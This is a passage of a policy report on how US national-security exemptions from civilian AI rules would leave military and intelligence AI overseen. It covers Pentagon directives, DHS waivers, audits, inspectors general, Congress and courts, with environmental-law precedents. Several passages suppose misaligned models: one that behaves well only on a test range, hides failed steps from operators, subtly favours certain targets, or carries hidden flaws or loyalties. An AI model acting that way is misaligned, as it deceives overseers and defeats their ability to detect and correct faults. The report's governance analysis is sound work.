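The best-known official proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist who covers AI objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

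The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give items that AI depends on a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. Despite the project's name, neither measure requires a single government laboratory. A supplier with too few chips would have to fill DX-rated orders first, which could quickly shift a great deal of compute to the project. But the rating wouldn't determine which safety rules apply to the model, so the exempt share would still depend on the wording of those rules.

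Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a more complete takeover in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and the national-security state to get "very heavily involved" in building AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on security grounds, claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and sell most of their compute to the leading developer. That would go well beyond the Act's usual use, which is to get the government's orders filled first.

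The US government has become more involved in AI, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But by mid-November 2026 it had relied on contracts, export controls and voluntary agreements, and hadn't taken over a developer. His forecast still has more than a year to run.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, disputes that a merger is inevitable. Forethought accepts that rising training costs may reduce the number of projects, but sees no reason why only one must remain. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, for example, two projects could split the market and both make money. Governments can also protect their security interests through defence contracts and partnerships, which is closer to what the US government has done so far.

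Forethought is very uncertain whether a merger would be good but leans against it. A single project would have no Western competitor to race and might get better protection from spies. But it might also provoke China to speed up and try harder to steal the model. The main worry is concentration of power, including the risk that a small group could use the project to seize control of a country.

One of its arguments applies directly to misaligned AI. With a single project, fewer independent people would have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice, and someone could more easily build a hidden loyalty into a model. Competitors partly make up for weak regulation today, because they can test each other's public models and publicise the faults. A merged and exempt project could lose scrutiny from both competitors and regulators.

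However, a merged project would not necessarily be exempt. Forethought suggests limiting such a project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and requiring it to share models close to its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Because civilians would use the results, the project's training wouldn't be exclusively military. If the exemption required an exclusively military purpose, the project could hold all the frontier compute in a country and still come under civilian safety rules. A later series, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), considers a project run jointly by several governments, which would also have to agree on whose exemptions applied.

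Nationalisation also has supporters who distrust the security agencies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State". A government that followed his advice could put the laboratories under a civilian agency, with public inspections and no national-security status. One that followed Aschenbrenner's forecast would probably classify most of their work. The exempt share could be close to zero under the first government and close to 100 percent under the second, even though both would own the same computers.

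## What oversight still applies to exempt systems?

An American military or intelligence system exempt from civilian AI rules still has overseers. Its own department issues directives and runs tests, and inspectors general, congressional committees, privacy bodies and courts can examine it with varying independence. Most of them are formally allowed to see classified work. But Congress and the Pentagon designed these checks mainly to catch waste, lawbreaking and weapons that don't work, and few of the overseers employ people who could tell whether a model was pursuing its own aims.

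| Overseer | Access to classified work | What it can do about a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| The department, under its own directives | Full | Refuse approval or withdraw the system |
| Operational testers | Full for the programmes they oversee | Report the fault, which can hold up production of a major weapon |
| Inspectors general | Broad, but the head of the agency can block an inquiry | Recommend changes |
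| Congressional committees | Broad, but they rely on agencies to tell them what exists | Cut funding or change the law |
| Privacy and civil-liberties bodies | Broad within their remit | Advise |
| Courts | Case by case | Order the agency to stop, if somebody can sue |

### What does the Pentagon require of autonomous weapons?

The Defense Department's best-known AI safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which has covered autonomous weapons since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive adds a senior-level review to the normal weapons review. Before formal development, a covered weapon needs approval from the undersecretaries for policy and for research, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the weapon needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the undersecretary for acquisition replaces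 the one for research. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but must now tell Congress about any waiver.

Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must carry out attacks as its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Testers must test the weapon again if the way it operates changes, for example because its software keeps learning.

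This is fairly close to a test for misalignment, since a weapon with its own aims would not follow its operator's intentions. But a model that could tell a test range from a battlefield might behave well only on the range. Testers also concentrate on what an enemy might do to the weapon rather than on possible hidden behavior in its own software.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve every shot, and the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which would be stricter than the directive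 requires. That practice may change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, and the new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, not the development of the models inside them. If a contractor built an armed drone around a frontier model, the drone would go through the senior review, but nobody would have to examine how the developer had trained the model.

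The directive also leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. A military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would therefore not need the senior review, and apparently a chatbot that suggests targets to a human planner wouldn't either. NOTUS notes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. Human approval offers some protection, but planners who receive hundreds of suggestions a day can't check each one thoroughly. If a model subtly favoured certain targets, each suggestion might look reasonable by itself.

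### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year. The yearly review makes sense because AI changes so quickly. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any AI policy could be out of date within six months.

The 90-day deadline worried Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, who sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions on 12 June. He asked:

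- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries might use autonomous-weapons incidents to cost the United States its access to foreign bases
- how it would balance speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates the weapons
- what would protect civilians in the countries that host US forces
- whether anyone had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory
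- who was responsible for reducing civilian harm.

Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. His questions about friendly fire would cover some effects of a misaligned model, but he didn't ask how the department would detect such a model.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he wanted Congress to write the role of human judgment into law. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update to the definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

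No new version of Directive 3000.09 appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or not released the new text. Congress should know which, because the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies even the existing version.

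The Pentagon is quickly expanding its use of autonomous weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Hegseth has also shortened the reviews for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This should stop officials from delaying requests, but it also makes rejecting a request more work than approving it.

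### A homeland security rule with a waiver

Unlike the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum, the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Directive 139-08 covers AI in national security systems and in the department's intelligence offices. MeriTalk reports that the directive bans staff from relying solely on AI output to arrest or search people, seize property, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. Officials can also order staff to retire a system whose use violates it, which would be a quick way to stop a misaligned model.

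DHS revised the directive in September 2026 to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

This last limit protects civilian systems more than national security systems. To lift a safety practice for a high-impact civilian system, the officer would still have to meet the Office of Management and Budget's stricter conditions for waivers. Those conditions don't apply to national security systems, so the officer would have more discretion over the systems that outsiders are least able to see. The Constitution would still limit some uses, such as a search based only on a model's prediction.

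MeriTalk mentions no expiry date for these waivers and no requirement to renew them or report them outside the department. A waiver would leave a written record, but perhaps only DHS would know about it.

A reasonable argument for allowing waivers is that officials may quietly reinterpret an absolute ban in an emergency, whereas a documented waiver leaves a record for inspectors to review. But the department could also have set an end date for each waiver and required a report to Congress.

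The revision also narrowed the human oversight requirement, which previously applied whenever staff used AI for significant or final decisions. It now applies to "high-impact" uses, a term taken from the Office of Management and Budget.

### Who tests military AI?

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. The director has access to the Defense Department's test records and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon generally can't go into full production until its operational tests are complete. Because the director's office can use classified data and realistic test ranges, it is probably more likely than any other American overseer to notice a weapon behaving unexpectedly.

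In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying that it had redundant functions the law didn't require. The Defense Department as a whole lost about 10 percent of its civilian staff that year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the department hadn't consistently analysed how the losses affected its readiness (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*). Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* adds that the department had no plan to review the effects afterwards.

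A smaller office can still delay production of a missile, but the law gives it less power over commercial AI. A military unit that subscribes to a chatbot usually isn't buying a major weapon, so the limit on production doesn't apply.

A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already run their own test agencies, so this would not be unusual, but a commander under orders to field drones quickly would also judge how well they worked. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), Shelby Oakley of the GAO said her office had published reports since 2022 on how leading companies develop and test products, and had encouraged the Pentagon to restructure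 its weapons buying accordingly.

A new Pentagon instruction on software may help more with misaligned coding agents. It took effect on 8 September and requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must approve any AI change to a function critical for safety or security (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Teams must also record which models and versions they used. If an AI company warned that one version of its model inserted hidden flaws, the Pentagon could use those records to find the affected software. The instruction has exemptions and extra handling rules for certain classified and intelligence work.

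### What have auditors found?

The GAO published an audit of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy on 14 October 2026. By February, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. These include Maven, which identifies objects in images and video. The auditors examined projects that included target recognition and AI agents.

The Pentagon had planned 64 efforts to put its policy into practice, and 29 were still unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its 10 posts and was unlikely to fill the rest during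 a reorganisation.

The GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, gives the results:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

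The first of these results may be a good sign, because a team that finds no risks may not have looked for any. The third is the most worrying for misalignment, though some projects were at an early stage and their teams may not have planned the monitoring yet. The principles are also weaker than a binding instruction, since they come from what Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, called "a memo".

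Two changes in the department weaken the policy further. In August 2025, the Pentagon had its chief AI officer, who oversees responsible AI, report to the undersecretary for research instead of directly to the deputy secretary, which added a layer between the officer and the secretary. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy said that "Responsible AI" means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Some of the restrictions developers set are safeguards, though they can inconvenience the military.

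The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage. It hadn't carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. After a previous audit, the department set up a yearly review of its AI strategy, which the GAO accepted as meeting its recommendation. But FEDweek reported that the department had no timeline for defining who counts as an AI worker.

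The GAO separately reviewed 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department, DHS and two civilian agencies, and recommended that all four agencies systematically collect lessons from such purchases. That could help one agency learn about problems another has had with a model.

All of these were audits of management. The GAO can discover that nobody is monitoring a model, but finding out whether the model is misaligned would require testing it. The GAO employs scientists and engineers who assess technology for Congress, but it has less power over the intelligence agencies, where the president can prevent it from suing for records about foreign intelligence activities.

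### Can inspectors general investigate?

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and report to the agency's head and Congress. They can demand documents, issue subpoenas and read classified files, but they can only recommend that an agency stop using a system. Their staff are mostly auditors and investigators, so they would usually need outside engineers to examine a frontier model. In 2020, the Defense Department's inspector general audited the protection of AI data and found mainly that military offices and contractors had not consistently applied basic security controls. The audit was useful for protecting the data from hackers, but it didn't assess whether the models did what their users intended.

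The defence secretary can stop some of the inspector general's work. The official text of section 408 of title 5, on GovInfo, puts the inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in certain security-related inquiries. CustomsMobile's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* reprints the list of subjects, which includes sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence and anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. According to an earlier version of the statute in LegalFix's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the secretary may forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish an audit that needs such information, but only after deciding that the ban is necessary to protect national security.

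The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the responsible congressional committees, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them the reasons, so Congress could wait two months for an explanation while the system stayed in use. The secretary could block an investigation of a misaligned targeting model, because it would almost certainly involve operational plans or intelligence. The secretary of homeland security has similar control over that department's inspector general, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §417*. Still, Congress must be told each time this power is used, so it leaves more of a record than an exclusion does.

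Presidents can also replace the inspectors. Days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, CBS News reported. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight who had sued because losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She had said at an earlier hearing that reinstatement might achieve little, since the president could immediately put them on leave and then remove them again (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*).

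The offices kept working after the dismissals. The Department of Veterans Affairs also lost its inspector general that month, yet in 2026 the inspector general's office published the critical review of AI chat tools in the department's hospitals. But inspectors general now know how easily a president can break the rule on dismissals, which may discourage them from reporting a serious fault in a weapon the president favours.

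### What can Congress see and stop?

Congress's armed services committees write the annual defence act, which sets rules for the Pentagon. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. Congress can ban a system or refuse to fund it, so it could stop a misaligned model even if the president wanted to keep it. But the president can veto a ban, and agencies may tell only a few members of Congress about the most secret programmes.

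Congress is better able to stop a problem than to detect one. Its committees have few technical staff and depend on agencies, whistleblowers and auditors to tell them about faults. If a classified model hid its failed steps from its operators, the committees would probably learn of it only after someone in the agency noticed.

A recent law requires the defence secretary to send the committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's version of the latest defence bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing, NOTUS reported in June. These duties would help Congress spot repeated faults, but the incident reports would cover only autonomous weapons, so a planning assistant's failures could still go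 unreported.

Don Bacon, the retiring Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation, told a May 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, with Adam Smith and Jack Reed in line to chair the two armed services committees (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). They will then be able to call hearings and demand documents about Directive 3000.09, which the minority party usually can't do by itself.

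### Privacy bodies and courts

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. It can read classified records and interview officials, but it can't order an agency to stop anything. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member, two short of the quorum it needs for formal decisions. One of them, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist, so the board also lost rare technical expertise.

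Agencies have their own privacy and civil-liberties officers, who answer to the agency's head. DHS dismissed most of the staff in its civil-rights office in March 2025. Even fully staffed, these offices would mainly check whether an AI system collected too much data or treated people unfairly. They might find a misaligned model by accident, for example if it searched files it had no permission to open.

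Judges can order an agency to stop using a system, but only if someone sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who sued couldn't show that the government was likely to monitor them. Someone harmed by a secret model would have the same difficulty. If the case did go ahead, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which sometimes ends a case.

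The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids part of this problem. Its judges hear classified evidence on certain kinds of surveillance, can reject the government's procedures and can appoint outside technology experts. The court could restrict an AI tool that broke the rules on handling intercepted messages. But it hears the cases the government brings, and these concern surveillance, not the safety of a model in a weapon or a cyber unit.

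### How do Britain and Europe compare?

Some European countries give outsiders more power over intelligence agencies before an operation starts. In Britain, independent judges must approve most surveillance warrants that ministers sign. The judges work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office also inspects the agencies' records and has a panel of technical advisers. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened, so the tribunal can hear cases that an American court would probably dismiss. Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker than its American counterparts in one respect, because ministers can withhold some sensitive information from it.

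The Netherlands has one body that approves the use of intrusive powers in advance and another that supervises the intelligence agencies afterwards. Under a temporary law in force since July 2024, the second body can order the agencies to stop certain cyber operations while they are under way, and no American inspector general has a comparable power. The Dutch government can appeal these orders to a court.

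France comes closest to outside review of the software itself. Its intelligence services may run algorithms on communications data to look for signs of terrorism, but an independent commission must first give its opinion on each algorithm and its settings. The commission has permanent, direct access to the algorithm while it runs. If the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, the case goes to France's highest administrative court.

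These bodies oversee surveillance and have no general authority over the models that armies use for weapons or planning. The French commission checks whether an algorithm complies with the law, which is easier to determine than whether a frontier model is hiding something from its operators.

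## What happened when US environmental law exempted national security?

The US Air Force has had to apply to Guam's environmental regulator for permission to explode expired munitions on the island, because most American environmental laws apply to the armed forces by default. A local nonprofit sued over the plan. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard arguments about whether the group could sue before the regulator had decided, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*.

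In *Hancock v. Train*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1976) held that federal sites didn't need state air-pollution permits. Congress amended the Clean Air Act a year later, and federal sites must now follow state and local air rules, including permit rules, on the same terms as private sites.

Each of the main pollution laws also lets the president lift its requirements for a particular site. The wording is very similar across these laws because Congress copied it from the Clean Air Act (Congressional Research Service, *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws*, 2002). Exemptions in the laws that protect animals work differently.

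| Law | Who decides | Required finding | How long it lasts | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | The president | "Paramount interest of the United States" | Up to one year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
| Clean Water Act | The president | The same | Up to one year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), on hazardous waste | The president | The same | Up to one year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
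| Marine Mammal Protection Act | The defence secretary, after consulting the commerce or interior secretary | Necessary for national defence | Up to two years, renewable | Within 30 days, to the armed services committees |
| Endangered Species Act | A committee of senior officials, which must agree if the defence secretary makes the finding | Necessary for national security | No limit in the security clause | None in the security clause |

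Apart from the last, these are waivers with an end date. The president also can't waive some requirements, such as the Clean Water Act's standards for new sources and toxic pollutants. Under that law's exemption clause (in 33 U.S.C. 1323), a lack of money justifies an exemption only if the president asked Congress for the money and didn't get it.

The clauses set much looser limits on the reasons for an exemption. None of them has criteria for deciding when an activity justifies the required finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008). The air and water laws also let the president exempt whole categories of "uniquely military" property, such as weapons and aircraft, by regulation. These exemptions have no end date, though the president must reconsider them every three years.

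The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, has no general exemption for national security. Courts have instead adjusted the remedy when an agency violates it. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that NEPA covered an underground nuclear test. The judges had serious doubts about the government's environmental study, but they let the test proceed for reasons of security and foreign policy.

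### Secret waste at Groom Lake

In the 1990s, workers from Area 51, a secret air base near Groom Lake in Nevada, claimed that the open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them. The government repeatedly refused to acknowledge that the base existed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

Rymer's opinion in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) describes two suits that former workers and a worker's widow brought under RCRA. One accused the Air Force of mishandling the waste, and the other accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the base or publish what it found.

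The workers' suit against the EPA soon led to an inspection of the base, which EPA staff carried out between December 1994 and March 1995. The Air Force also compiled an inventory of its waste. Nevada officials with the right clearances received the inspection report, and the EPA and the Air Force signed an agreement on future compliance. Civilian inspectors could evidently examine a highly secret base, but they did so only after the workers sued.

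RCRA also requires the EPA to publish such reports, and the trial judge found that it made no exception for classified information. He ruled that the EPA had to publish them unless the president exempted the base. On 29 September 1995, President Clinton exempted it only from rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. The base still had to handle its waste lawfully and admit inspectors with security clearances.

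The exemption could last only a year, so presidents kept renewing it. President Clinton notified Congress of his latest renewal in January 1999 (Clinton, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the United States Air Force Operating Location*, 1999). President George W. Bush signed another in September 2003, in much the same words that Clinton had used eight years earlier (Federal Register, *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada*, 2003). There is little evidence that the yearly deadline led anyone to reconsider the exemption.

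The workers lost every claim in their suit against the Air Force because the government used the state-secrets privilege to withhold evidence. The Air Force secretary claimed the privilege for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force argued that an enemy could piece together a secret from details that were harmless on their own. The judges read classified statements in private and agreed. Without the evidence, the workers couldn't prove that there had been any hazardous waste at the base.

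The workers had argued that RCRA's exemption clause replaced the state secrets privilege, so that only the president could shield the base. The appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The exemption was narrow and left a public record, but the government could still defeat the workers' claims by invoking the privilege. An AI law with an equally careful exemption clause would have the same weakness unless it also dealt with the privilege.

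### Secrecy and readiness at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has twice considered how far NEPA binds the Navy. Around 1980, the Navy was building bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. Local campaigners wanted it to publish a study of the risks of storing such weapons there, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to. An appeals court ordered the Navy to write a study that assumed it would store them.

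The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Because information about where the Navy kept nuclear weapons was properly classified, the Navy didn't have to publish a study. It still had to study the effects for its own use if it proposed to store nuclear weapons in the bunkers, but no court could check whether it had complied with NEPA.

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) concerned 14 exercises in which the Navy trained for combat off southern California. The exercises used a type of sonar that can injure whales and other marine mammals. The defence secretary had exempted this kind of sonar from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, for six months in June 2006 and for two years in January 2007. But those exemptions covered only that act, and environmental groups sued under other laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act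 (NEPA).

A judge let the Navy's sonar exercises continue under restrictions. In January 2008, President Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law, and White House environmental officials used emergency rules to approve a substitute for the usual NEPA study. The lower courts left the restrictions in place anyway, and the Navy asked the Supreme Court to lift two of them, which required it to shut down the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce sonar power in sea conditions that carry sound unusually far.

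The Supreme Court sided with the Navy. It held that anyone seeking such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It added that even if such harm were likely, the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to whales. The Court didn't decide whether the Navy had broken NEPA. The restrictions that the Navy hadn't challenged stayed in force.

In *Winter*, the Navy said it had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, cited the Navy's own assessment, which predicted 170,000 disturbances of the animals' behaviour and 564 physical injuries. Anyone asking a court to stop a classified AI system would probably have no such forecast, and without one would find it very hard to show that harm was likely.

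### Self-regulation at the nuclear weapons plants

The closest environmental parallel to an AI exclusion is the regulation of America's nuclear weapons factories, which involved none of the clauses in the table. From the 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Energy Department ran these factories and wrote and enforced most of their environmental rules, while under constant pressure to produce more weapons.

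After Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) in 1976, the Energy Department maintained that the law didn't cover its nuclear weapons plants. RCRA does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and the department read this as excluding the plants altogether. The department could have asked the president for yearly exemptions instead, but each would have required a signed finding and a report to Congress.

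The department lost this argument in a case about its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1983 it released a previously secret report showing that about two million pounds of mercury had been lost or were unaccounted for at the plant. Environmental groups sued, and in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* (1984) a federal judge ruled that RCRA applied to the plant's hazardous waste. The Atomic Energy Act continued to govern purely radioactive material.

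Practice at the plants was slower to change. In June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Rockwell International, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 to crimes under RCRA and the Clean Water Act and paid a fine of $18.5 million. By then Congress had set up an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to advise on safety at such plants.

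States could order the plants to obey environmental law but had little power to punish past violations. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for breaking RCRA or the Clean Water Act at a uranium plant. Congress reversed this for RCRA six months later in the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which also required the department to draw up plans for treating waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

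In recent years, the GAO has put the Energy Department's environmental liability, the estimated future cost of cleanup, at more than $500 billion, not counting money already spent. Most of that is for the legacy of weapons production. At Hanford in Washington state, more than 50 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste sit in underground tanks, some of which have leaked.

Self-regulation does not account for the whole cleanup cost. Much of the waste dates from the 1940s to the 1960s, when private factories also polluted with few legal limits, and most of Y-12's mercury escaped before Congress passed RCRA. Making plutonium would have left dangerous waste under any regulator. But self-regulation clearly delayed finding and correcting the contamination. Private companies had to follow the hazardous-waste rules while the Department of Energy was still arguing that its plants were exempt.

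### How often have officials used the exemptions?

Officials rarely used the formal exemptions before 2025. The main publicly known cases are:

| Year | Law | What the exemption covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | RCRA and other environmental laws | Fort Allen, an Army base in Puerto Rico |
| 1995 onwards | RCRA | Disclosure of classified information about Groom Lake |
| 2006 and 2007 | Marine Mammal Protection Act | Navy sonar |
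| 2008 | Coastal Zone Management Act | Navy exercises off California |
| 2025 | Clean Air Act | Toxic emissions from coal plants, chemical factories and other private sites |
| March 2026 | Endangered Species Act | Oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico |
| April 2026 | Clean Water Act | Fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada |

The Pentagon says the numbers are low because the procedure doesn't suit it. According to a 2008 Congressional Research Service report, the department considered case-by-case exemptions onerous because it constantly trains at hundreds of sites, and it found the time limits incompatible with recurring exercises. Starting with its proposals for fiscal year 2003, it asked Congress for broader exemptions from six laws.

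Congress agreed to some of these proposals. It told the Interior Department to write a rule allowing the armed forces to kill migratory birds unintentionally during training, provided that they limit significant harm. It also created the marine mammal exemption and exempted military land with a suitable conservation plan from designation as critical habitat. But it refused to relax the laws on air pollution, solid waste and contaminated sites, where members worried about human health.

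In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that environmental rules had led the armed forces to cancel, delay or alter some training, but readiness data didn't show that this had hampered the military overall. It concluded that the Pentagon had not made a sound case for the exemptions Congress was refusing. Security agencies would probably react to a time-limited AI waiver much as the Pentagon did, by asking for a permanent exemption once the paperwork became a burden. Legislators would then need evidence of how much the rule was hindering the agencies' work.

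President Trump has used the exemptions more freely, including for private industry. In 2025 he relied on a national-security clause in the Clean Air Act to give dozens of coal plants, among other sites, two extra years to meet tighter limits on toxic emissions. The clause requires the president to find both that the exemption serves national security and that the technology to comply isn't available.

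The water exemption of April 2026 is more conventional. *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026) lifted most water-pollution rules for the training for one year, while an environmental group's lawsuit over it was pending. The White House argued that excessive regulation threatened operations, and said the flights would still meet "the toughest Federal standards". Those are presumably the standards for new sources and toxic pollutants, which the president cannot lift.

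The other exemption of 2026 is far larger and covers all oil and gas activities in the federal programme for the Gulf. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Endangered Species Committee that national security required the exemption, and the committee granted it unanimously on 31 March. The committee had granted only two exemptions before, in 1979 and 1992, neither for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

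Hegseth based his case on oil supplies during the war with Iran. CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* reports that he said lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production in the Gulf. His concern had some basis. In 2024 a court struck down the scientific opinion that the drilling's legal protection depended on, and the industry warned that a gap before the next opinion could stop work. But officials issued a new one in time to prevent a gap. Environmental groups represented by Earthjustice complain that the finding treats a court ruling that might never come as a threat to national security.

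The committee decided that the usual application, standards and mitigation requirements don't apply once the defence secretary makes a security finding. Its order, published in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), lasts as long as the drilling does. The order covers leases issued up to about 2029, and the government expects a lease to last 40 years, so the exemption could still apply in the late 2060s. Some protective measures already in the drilling programme remain.

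By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on whether the security finding was justified. A Maryland judge dismissed a separate suit over the new scientific opinion because the exemption had made the suit moot. In November, a Washington court dismissed three challenges because only appeals courts can hear them. Environmental groups had withdrawn their appeals-court petitions, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), though they could still appeal the Washington dismissals. The oil and gas interests still in the appeals court want it to decide whether the committee can attach protective conditions to an exemption. The court will hear them on 6 January 2027.

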